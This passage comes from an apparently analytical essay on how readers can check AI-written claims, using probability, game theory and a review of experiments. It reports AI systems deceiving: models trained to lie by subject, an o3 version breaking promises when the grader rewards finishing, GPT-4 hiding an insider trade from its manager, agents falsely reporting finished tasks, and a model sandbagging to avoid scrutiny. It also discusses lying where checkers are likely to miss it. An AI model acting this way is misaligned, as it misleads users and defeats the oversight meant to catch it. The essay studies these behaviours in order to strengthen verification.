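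One difficult check can therefore be stronger evidence than a hundred easy ones. Suppose a deceiver always lies in its summaries and a careful reading catches this 30% of the time. One summary that survives such a reading lowers the probability of deception from 50% to 41%. If the reader is an engineer who would catch the lie 80% of the time, the probability falls to 17%. These checks work only because the deceiver expected them to be rare, so making checks unpredictable is an obvious remedy.

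### Misleading with true statements

A deceiver can also mislead people with literally true statements, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls "paltering."

Suppose there have been ten trials of heat pumps in old houses. Each had a 70% chance of finding savings if heat pumps work in such houses, and a 30% chance if they don't. Three trials found savings and seven didn't, so the full record favours, by about 30 to 1, the view that heat pumps don't work there. A system that cites only the three successes makes no false claim, and its citations all check out. But a reader who takes those three for the whole record will conclude that the odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of heat pumps. To discover the problem, the reader has to search for the omitted trials, which takes far longer than opening three links.

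*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how models present a fixed set of facts when given a reason to slant them. In each of 160 scenarios, a model received three favourable and three unfavourable facts about, for example, a financial product, and summarised them for someone making a decision. One version of the instructions asked for neutral support. The other gave the model a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, without saying how to pursue it.

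Across 12 models and settings, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. The largest shift, in a small Llama model, was about one fact in every 11 scenarios. But every model moved favourable facts forward, and the share of comparisons in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. Every model also described the facts in language that better suited the goal, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". These shifts are modest, and Giannouris and colleagues didn't test whether they changed anyone's decision. The experiment may also understate how selective models are with longer documents, because six facts fit easily into a summary, while a model summarising a 40-page report has to leave most things out.

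Better checking may push a speaker from lying towards omission. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one language model describe something like a used car to another model, which could pay to verify some of the details. Both models' instructions specified what they stood to gain. In one comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast was the seller and GPT-5 mini the buyer. When the researchers removed all checks and made claims free, the seller invented and exaggerated much more. When the buyer could see the truth about anything the seller mentioned, the seller largely stopped inventing details but left out unfavourable ones. Despite these omissions, the buyer judged the car most accurately under full checking.

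Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume the worst about missing details, but readers of AI answers seldom know what is missing. Requiring every message to be verifiable doesn't necessarily hurt a manipulative sender. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that the sender may do better or worse under such a rule than with cheap talk, depending on what the two sides want.

### The false friend

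A deceiver can also choose when to lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A deceptive adviser therefore has a reason to do the same for a while, and then to lie when a single lie is worth more than the trust it will destroy.

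Suppose a false friend answers a homeowner's questions for a year. It would gain 1 point by lying about which light bulbs to buy and 50 by lying about the heat pump. The owner always discovers a lie eventually and then stops listening. Lying about light bulbs would lose the false friend its chance to gain 50 points, so it tells the truth about them. When the owner asks about the heat pump, only 20 small questions remain. The false friend now lies because it would gain 50 points and lose at most 20.

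A true friend would have given the same answers all year, so those answers shouldn't have changed the owner's suspicion. They would be some evidence of honesty if some false friends were impatient. If 30 in 100 false friends would have lied early, on a small question, a clean record would lower a 50% suspicion to 41%.

The system profits from this lie even though exposure is certain. The separation condition depends on the assumption that an exposed lie earns nothing, but here the owner finds out only after buying, and the system keeps its commission. A lie whose gain survives exposure is worth telling whenever B is greater than u + q·L. If the gain B is 50, the loss L is 20 and a vague answer earns nothing (u = 0), even certain checking after the purchase would not deter the lie, so the owner would have to check beforehand.

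People often start small when dealing with strangers. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a related problem in which the adviser doesn't know the motives of the person being advised. They find that when the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes grow over the relationship. Starting small limits what an impatient false friend can take, but a patient one will pass the early tests, and the prospect of larger stakes gives it more reason to wait.

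Overall accuracy is an especially poor test for this kind of deceiver. If one question in 1,000 is worth lying about, a chatbot that lies on every such question is still honest in 99.9% of its answers.

### Models that researchers trained or told to deceive

Whether AI systems can be said to do any of this depends partly on which studies one counts. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) separates experiments that set up goals or incentives to deceive from studies of agents that misreport their work without instruction or incentive to do so. Researchers can also train deception into a model, which shows what a model can learn but is little evidence of what ordinary training produces.

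In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) trained four models from OpenAI and Google to mislead on one subject, such as history or music, and to stay accurate on others. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered correctly. The models gave deceptive answers 45% to 92% of the time on the chosen subjects and 3% to 5% of the time on the others.

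For one of these models, GPT-4o, the rates were 65% on the chosen subject and 3% on the others. A model with those rates would pass ten checks on the other subjects about 74% of the time, so ten correct answers there should lower a 50% suspicion only to about 42%. A single correct answer on the chosen subject would lower the same 50% to 26%. The models are now old, and they had been taught to select by subject rather than to estimate the chance of a check. But a model could often use subject as a substitute for that estimate, because readers can check some subjects much more easily than others.

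A newer experiment did vary which claims an auditor would check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five Qwen and DeepSeek models how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. For example, a model might say it expected an employer to hire a particular candidate because the job required punctuality. An auditor can test this by removing the requirement and seeing whether the answer changes, but has the resources to test only some parts.

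Under one rule, the auditor mostly tested the parts that the model had called important. Each test used only a few trials, so even an accurate report lost some points to chance, and a model could avoid all tests by reporting that nothing had mattered. Under the other rule, the chance of a test didn't depend on the report. The models chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected score for each option, they overwhelmingly chose to report that nothing had mattered under the first rule, and chose the accurate report under the second.

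That result mainly shows that models pick the option with the highest number beside it. When the models had to work out the scores from a description of the rule, they adapted much less. But over repeated rounds with feedback, under-reporting became more common under the first rule, most clearly in the two strongest models. So these models could learn from experience to avoid checks, but they weren't good at deducing how.

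### Honesty that depends on the grader

Training provides this kind of experience. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score will act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty, so a good score can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so they gave the copies no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. Each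 copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late version only when it believed honesty earned points would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. In a second task, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the late version's behavior again depended much more than the early one's on what it believed about the grader. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership regarded broken commitments as a failure, considered how the grader would mark the task, and then broke its promise without telling the user.

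These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues also varied what the grader rewards, not whether anybody checks. Still, a model that is honest because it expects points for honesty has no such reason where nobody awards points. The experiment is the most worrying evidence here because the selective honesty seems to have developed during training that wasn't designed to produce it.

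Tests like this may get harder to run. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a model may recognise that a preference stated in the prompt is a test. They show that GPT-5.5 did recognise this, and then followed the user's preference over the grader's.

### Models that nobody told to deceive

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Apollo Research, 2023) describes an early case of a model deceiving someone without being told or trained to. In a stock-trading simulation, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip, knowing that management would disapprove, then consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The researchers briefly varied the setting, including the perceived risk of being caught. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

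*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether eight older models lied more when a lie could benefit them. In a competitive game, each model made a choice and then told the other player what it had chosen, before that player moved. The message contradicted the choice in 19% of games overall. The rate fell to 4% when the other player had already moved and a lie could no longer achieve anything. GPT-4 Turbo lied in 23 of 144 games when the other player had yet to move, and in none when the other player had already moved. The experiment shows that models can lie selectively without being told to, although bluffing may be a fair move in such a game, and the experiment varied how useful a lie was, not how likely it was to be exposed.

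Recent models also misreport ordinary work. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, put them under various kinds of pressure, and compared the models' reports with records of their actions. One agent had to forward a return label but found the file unreadable. It created its own file with the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the label. Another agent admitted the problem but got a lower score for completing the task. Grading on that score alone would have rewarded the agent that misreported.

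Gemini 3.1 Pro misreported most often. GPT-6 Astra did so in only a few cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in none of the cases the automated judge could decide. For most models, the misleading reports were mainly outright falsehoods that the record contradicted. A deceiver would have no reason to avoid these unless it expected someone to read the record, rather than the user seeing only the report. The researchers didn't vary who would see the record, so careless reporting remains a possible explanation.

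One anecdote suggests more directly that a model considered whether it would be checked. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model getting unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitting a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Whether honesty spreads to unchecked claims

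Selective accuracy will plausibly be rare. Developers train models on claims that graders can check, and a model could satisfy those graders with the single rule of saying what it believes. A selective deceiver needs a more complicated rule, because it has to know the truth, estimate the chance of a check, and decide whether a lie is worth the risk. If training tends to find simple solutions, it may produce general honesty even though graders can check only some claims. Models also have limited ability to work out the audit rule for themselves, which fits this view.

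Dispositions trained in one area sometimes spread to others. Vaugrante and colleagues found that training GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on false answers to trivia questions also made them produce more toxic text, although the training examples contained none. Honesty trained on a narrow set of questions might spread too. But the same researchers also got models to deceive on one subject with little effect on others, so a model can be honest on some subjects and dishonest on others when training rewards that difference.

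The argument's weaker step is its assumption that honesty is the simplest rule that fits. "Say whatever the grader will accept" is about as simple, and it scores better wherever the grader makes mistakes. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to favour this rule because it works in many different environments. Safety training might counteract this, and their o3 versions had none. A direct test would train a model for honesty only on claims that graders can check, then measure its honesty on other claims, but such tests seem scarce.

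The other argument for general honesty is that lies are hard to keep up. When Vaugrante and colleagues told models to lie consistently throughout a conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 lied in most of their first answers but in only about 7–8% of follow-ups. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that many models that lied under pressure admitted it when asked later. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models work through a long series of connected business tasks for a simulated supervisor. One misrepresentation sometimes led to a chain of others, and the supervisor's trust fell as the deception continued, even when the work still looked good.

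This argument seems to be getting weaker as models improve. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner than most of the models in the first of these experiments, kept lying in 91% of follow-ups, and about three-quarters of those lies were consistent with the original. Xu and colleagues also found that some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived substantially in the long one. A selective deceiver can also avoid much of the difficulty, because it has no false story to maintain if it leaves out seven trials, and it never has to reconcile what it told different people if it lies in separate private chats.

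Suppose a reader has a 50% suspicion that an AI is deceptive. The reader thinks 70% of deceivers would lie in 20% of their claims, regardless of which ones readers check, and the other 30% would always be accurate where readers check. If the AI passes ten checks, the suspicion falls to about 27%. Passing more checks of the same kind can rule out the first group of deceivers, but it can never lower the suspicion below 23%.

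## Random checks and cheaper checks

A system that is accurate only where readers check has to predict which claims they will check. Readers can defeat the prediction by drawing claims at random once they have the answer. Take an AI-written report on heat pumps with 40 citations, 4 of them false. A reader who looks up only the statistics may never reach the false ones. If the reader draws 5 citations by lot, the chance that all 5 are sound is

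(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 57%,

so the reader draws at least one false citation 43% of the time. With 10 checks the chance is 70%, and with 20 it is 95%. At 10 minutes a check, 5 checks take 50 minutes, while checking all 40 would take nearly seven hours.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every false citation they check. If they recognise only half of them, 5 checks expose one 23% of the time. Random selection raises the chance that someone checks a claim the deceiver thought safe, but it doesn't make the claim any easier to judge. A deceiver could still falsely advise that a heat pump would suit a particular house better than new windows, with almost as little risk of being caught as before.

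Random checks are also likely to miss a single lie. If only one of the 40 citations is false, 5 random checks will find it one time in eight. A reader making a decision should therefore check the claim it depends on and choose the rest at random. The random choice can also favour important claims, as long as every claim has more than a tiny chance of being checked.

### What one exposed lie has to cost

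Whether these odds deter a deceiver depends on what the reader does after finding a false citation. Suppose each citation the reader believes earns the system 1 point, and a vague statement earns nothing. The system has 36 true citations, so it can earn 36 points honestly.

If the reader only crosses out the false citations they find, adding 4 false ones gains the system 3.5 points on average, because each has a one-in-eight chance of being among the 5 that the reader checks. If the reader instead discards the whole report after one failure, the system gets 40 points 57% of the time and nothing otherwise, or about 23 on average. Adding just one false citation would still reduce its average to about 32. The second rule deters false citations because the system also loses its points for the true ones when a false one is found.

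This rule penalises honest mistakes. About 16% of the citations in the *OpenBioRQ* audit were invented or unsupported. At that rate, a report with 40 citations would contain about 6 bad ones. Five random checks would find at least one of them 58% of the time, so a reader who followed the rule strictly would reject most reports from a system that was only careless. It makes more sense to respond to the first failure by checking more citations and seeing whether the errors all favour the same conclusion.

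### How one check can be enough

Economists have worked out how much a single random check can achieve. In the main example of *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a company wants to know a programmer's skill in mathematics and in coding but can test only one. The candidate knows both scores and wants their sum to look as high as possible.

Suppose a candidate's true scores are 0.6 for mathematics and 0.2 for coding. The company asks the candidate to report both scores, then picks one skill to test, with a probability equal to that skill's share of the reported total. An honest candidate takes the mathematics test 75% of the time and the coding test 25% of the time, and gets credit for 0.8 either way.

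A candidate who claims 0.6 for coding as well reports a total of 1.2 and faces the coding test half the time. If the company gives no credit to anyone it catches lying, this candidate gets 1.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Claiming 0.3 for coding instead lowers the total to 0.9 and the chance of a coding test to one in three, so the average is still 0.6. A larger exaggeration raises both the total claimed and the chance of being caught, and the two effects cancel exactly. An honest candidate always gets more credit, so the company can believe both scores after testing only one.

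The result depends on the lie discrediting the untested claim. If the company just corrected the coding score to 0.2 and still believed the mathematics score, the liar who claimed 0.6 would average 1.0, more than the 0.8 for honesty. The company can still give credit for the 0.2 it measured, provided it stops believing the untested 0.6. The liar then averages 0.7, which is less than the honest score.

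The same method works for any number of claims. In the report with 40 equally valuable citations, a single random check would expose one of the 4 false ones 10% of the time. The system would average 90% of 40 points, or 36, which is what it could earn honestly. One check therefore removes the gain from lying, and with five checks the system would score clearly lower by lying than by being honest.

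Carroll and Egorov also describe a gentler version in which the candidate states only the ratio between the scores, here 3 to 1. The company tests mathematics 75% of the time and works out the other score from the ratio. A candidate who claims 1 to 1 gets credit for 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test, which averages 0.8, so the candidate gains nothing by lying. This version suits people who don't know their own abilities exactly, because a small misjudgement leads to a small error rather than total disbelief. It also gives the company a reason to run the test. If candidates report both scores and the company expects honesty, it already believes them, so even a cheap test seems pointless. Readers in the inspection game stopped checking for the same reason.

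### When one check is too few

The method works when the speaker's gain is "submodular", which roughly means that looking good in one respect is worth no more to someone who also looks good in another. With two claims, the company can learn everything if having both believed is worth no more to the speaker than the sum of what each is worth when believed alone. The programmer's scores meet this condition because they are added together. A job for which only the better skill matters also meets it, and there the company can test whichever skill the candidate reports as higher.

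The method fails when claims are worth more together than separately. Suppose the owner of the old house will buy a heat pump, and the system will get its commission, only if the owner believes both that heat pumps lower bills in insulated houses and that this house has enough insulation. If just one claim is true, an honest answer earns the system nothing, so it has nothing to lose by lying about the other. To deter a lie about either claim, the owner would have to check that claim every time. The owner can't do this for both with only one check, and choosing at random lets the lie succeed half the time.

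Only a penalty from outside the conversation would help here, and with a 50% chance of exposure, it would have to be larger than the commission. This limits the result considerably, since many practical decisions are yes-or-no choices that require several things to be true at once. The method should work better when the speaker's reward grows with each believed claim, as it might if graders award points for every supported statement. Carroll and Egorov also assume that the speaker knows whether its own claims are true, which a careless system often doesn't.

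### Who should choose what to check

A speaker's suggestion about which claim to check can be useful, even though a reader might reasonably suspect a trick. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a seller who always wants to make the sale and a buyer who can inspect one feature of the product. Because the buyer can only buy or not buy, the condition for learning everything fails. The seller can still usefully say which features are best, without saying whether they are good. The buyer inspects one of the named features at random and buys if it is good. The seller has no reason to name the wrong features, because that would make a failed inspection more likely.

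In the numerical example, a product has four features and is equally likely to have any number of good ones from zero to four. The table shows what the buyer learns from one inspection.

| Seller names | Chance that the inspected feature is good | Average number of good features if it is | Average number if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best feature | 80% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Its best two | 70% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
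| Its best three | 60% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| None | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Although a good result means less when the seller chose the feature, a bad result means more, because if the feature the seller called best is bad, the product has no good features. A reader could likewise ask an AI system for its best-supported claim and check it first. A failure would be strong evidence against the rest of the answer, though a pass would be only weak evidence for it.

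The seller's advice is useful only at some prices. If the product is too expensive, the buyer would rather inspect a feature the seller didn't name, because finding that one good would be stronger evidence about the others. Ball and Gao also prove a limit that holds however the buyer and seller communicate. A product with three good features must sell at least three-quarters as often as one with four, because the seller of the weaker product can send the same message and be caught only if the buyer inspects the one bad feature.

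Laboratory evidence suggests that having a check matters more than who chooses it. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment in which a sender saw two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and told a receiver their values. The receiver earned money by accepting hands that totalled at least 11 and rejecting the rest, while the sender earned money whenever the receiver accepted. Without checks, receivers decided correctly 52% of the time. This rose to 78% when they could look at one card of their choice and to 77% when the sender chose the card. In an easier version, where hands had to total at least 9, the figures were 64%, 87% and 83%. The difference between the two ways of choosing wasn't statistically significant in either version, but with only eight groups of players in each, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

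Checks did not make the senders much more honest, but they changed how senders lied. In the main version, senders told the truth about 12% of bad hands without checks and about 20% with them, which was not a significant difference. With checks, senders who had a bad hand with one high card usually reported the high card truthfully and exaggerated the low one. This selective accuracy occurred in 79% of cases when the sender chose which card to show and in 61% when the receiver chose.

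When the two claimed values differed, receivers checked the higher one 65% of the time, and no receiver checked it every time. These semi-random checks exposed a false report in 30% of the hands that senders described as good, compared with under 4% when senders chose the card. Receivers who caught a false report rejected the hand at least 93% of the time, and they were right to, because only about 10% of such hands were good. So people tend to let one exposed lie discredit the rest, as the theory requires.

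### What the cheaper checks test

Random sampling is useful when each check takes so much work that only a few can be done. Software can reduce that work enough to check every citation. The chance of catching a bad citation then depends only on how well the check detects errors. These tools differ in which of the four requirements for a good citation they test.

| Check | Work exists | Details are right | Source supports the claim | Answer depended on the source |
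|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking the reference up in a database | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Showing an exact quotation | Yes, if software copies it from the source | No | Helps the reader to judge | No |
| Having a second AI system read the source | Yes, if it opens the source | Partly | Yes, with errors | No |
| Changing the source and asking again | No | No | No | Yes, roughly |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured how much a database lookup helps. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, to write references for 931 real papers, given each paper's title and first one or two authors. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests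 the models relied on memory even though they could search.

The researchers then had the models revise their references against records that a program had fetched from bibliographic databases. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced new errors at a rate of only 0.8%. Giving the models the lookup tool while they were still searching worked less well and introduced errors at a rate of 4.8%, so how developers build in a check can matter as much as whether they include one.

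More than a fifth of the references still contained an error after the revision. The test also used only papers that exist, so it doesn't show how well the tool catches invented ones. Programs that look for invented references raise many false alarms. In the audit of language-processing conferences, only a tenth of the papers that the matching program flagged contained an invented reference.

Quotations make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim. GopherCite, an early example that DeepMind presented in 2022, backed up its answers with passages from web pages, and the software ensured that each quotation matched the page word for word. The citation feature that Anthropic added to its programming interface in 2025 also extracts passages from documents the user supplies. For the 40-page trial report, a quotation would save the owner the three minutes spent finding the passage.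 But an accurate quotation can still mislead by leaving out context. "Bills fell by 12% on average" may be the report's exact words, while the fact that all the houses had insulation appears ten pages earlier.

A second AI system could read those ten pages in seconds. Suppose it checks 100 citations, 16 of which don't support their claims, and catches 80% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the good ones (these error rates are invented). It would flag about 13 bad citations and 8 good ones. A person could examine these 21 in three and a half hours, instead of nearly 17 hours for all 100, and would miss only the 3 or so bad citations that the AI didn't flag.

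### A checker with the same blind spots

This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the speaker's. If both systems learned from similar text, a passage that misled one may well mislead the other. Suppose the checker repeats the speaker's mistake on half of the 16 bad citations and catches 80% of the rest. It would then miss about 10 bad citations instead of 3. Either way, the reader would see the two systems agree on the citations the checker missed.

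The problem is worse with a deceiver, which can lie where it expects the checker to miss it. Developers usually measure a checker on ordinary mistakes, and a checker that catches 80% of those might catch none of the lies a deceiver chooses to tell. In that case no penalty could deter the lies, because the deceiver would have no chance of being caught. A deceiver that is a copy of the checker would be well placed to predict what the checker misses.

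People can partly measure how often a checker misses bad citations by inserting known bad ones and counting how many it catches. They can also examine a random sample of the citations it approved. A checker that draws on different information, such as a bibliographic database for authors and dates, should also help. Even then, someone has to check where the answer key came from. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same lookup tool to build much of theirs, so a mistake in its database could count as correct. They reduced this risk by comparing the records with other databases.

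### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics makes checking a proof easy and nearly perfectly reliable. Mathematicians can spend months looking for a mistake in a long proof, but if the author also writes the proof for a checking program such as Lean, anyone can run the program to find out whether every step follows.

An invalid proof would fail before anyone believed it, so the author would gain nothing from submitting one. In the separation condition, q is close to 1 and the penalty no longer matters.

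Readers still have to trust Lean itself and the match between the formal statement and the claim in English. Suppose an AI system presents a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. If its formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, Lean would accept a valid proof of a trivial theorem. A specialist can rule this out by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the proof. A second AI system that compared the formal and English statements might overlook the same mistake, so the person who compares them should know the definitions from another source.

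Few answers to the questions people ask AI systems can be checked this way. No program can prove that a heat pump will suit a particular house. A program could recalculate the 12% average saving from the trial's published data, but this wouldn't show that the researchers had measured the bills correctly or chosen typical houses.

### When cheaper checking leaves people knowing less

Cheaper checks can also change how much a speaker chooses to reveal. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) describes a sender who pays to inform the public, and pays more for more informative evidence. Each audience member sees the evidence and can then pay to learn the truth for certain.

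Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to fund a public trial of a new heat pump. Buyers think the pump has a 30% chance of working in houses like theirs, and they will buy it if they think the chance is at least 50%. With one set of costs in the model, the manufacturer's best option is a trial that proves the pump unsuitable 40% of the time and otherwise raises the buyers' estimate to 50%. If the average cost of a private check falls by 30%, the manufacturer's best option is to fund no trial.

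| | Before checks become cheaper | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who check for themselves | 42% | 60% |
| Buyers who end up knowing the truth | 82% | 60% |
| Buyers who make the wrong decision | 9% | 12% |

More buyers check, but fewer learn the truth. Everyone used to learn from the trial when the pump was unsuitable, but the trial is no longer worthwhile for the manufacturer. This is because more buyers now check after an encouraging result and discover that the pump doesn't work, while more doubtful buyers check without a trial and discover that it does. Buyers save a little on checking, but not enough to make up for their worse decisions. The manufacturer is also worse off in this example, although with other costs it can gain by saying less.

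The effect arises only if informative evidence is expensive for the manufacturer and buyers need similar levels of confidence before they buy. If evidence is cheap enough, cheaper checking leaves the amount of public information unchanged or increases it. If the confidence buyers require is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the manufacturer won't fund any trial that costs money, regardless of the cost of checking. The model also assumes that the manufacturer commits to a trial in advance and can't falsify the result, so checks fill gaps in people's knowledge rather than expose lies.

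Adding a link takes an AI system almost no computing power, so easier checking shouldn't discourage links for this reason. Reading a 40-page report carefully before answering takes more, and a developer might cut back on that reading if users could easily check for themselves.

Lukyanov and Safaryan also find that, with the public evidence held fixed, sharing results makes people check less, since they may hear the answer from someone else, but leaves them better off on average. Suppose two people would each check 10% of the time on their own. If they always share their findings, each learns the truth about 17% of the time. If they would each have checked 70% of the time, sharing cuts their checking to about 41%. Each then learns the truth only about 65% of the time, but the effort they save more than makes up for this. Readers of AI answers seldom check, so a public record of the errors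 they find would probably both increase what they know and save them work.
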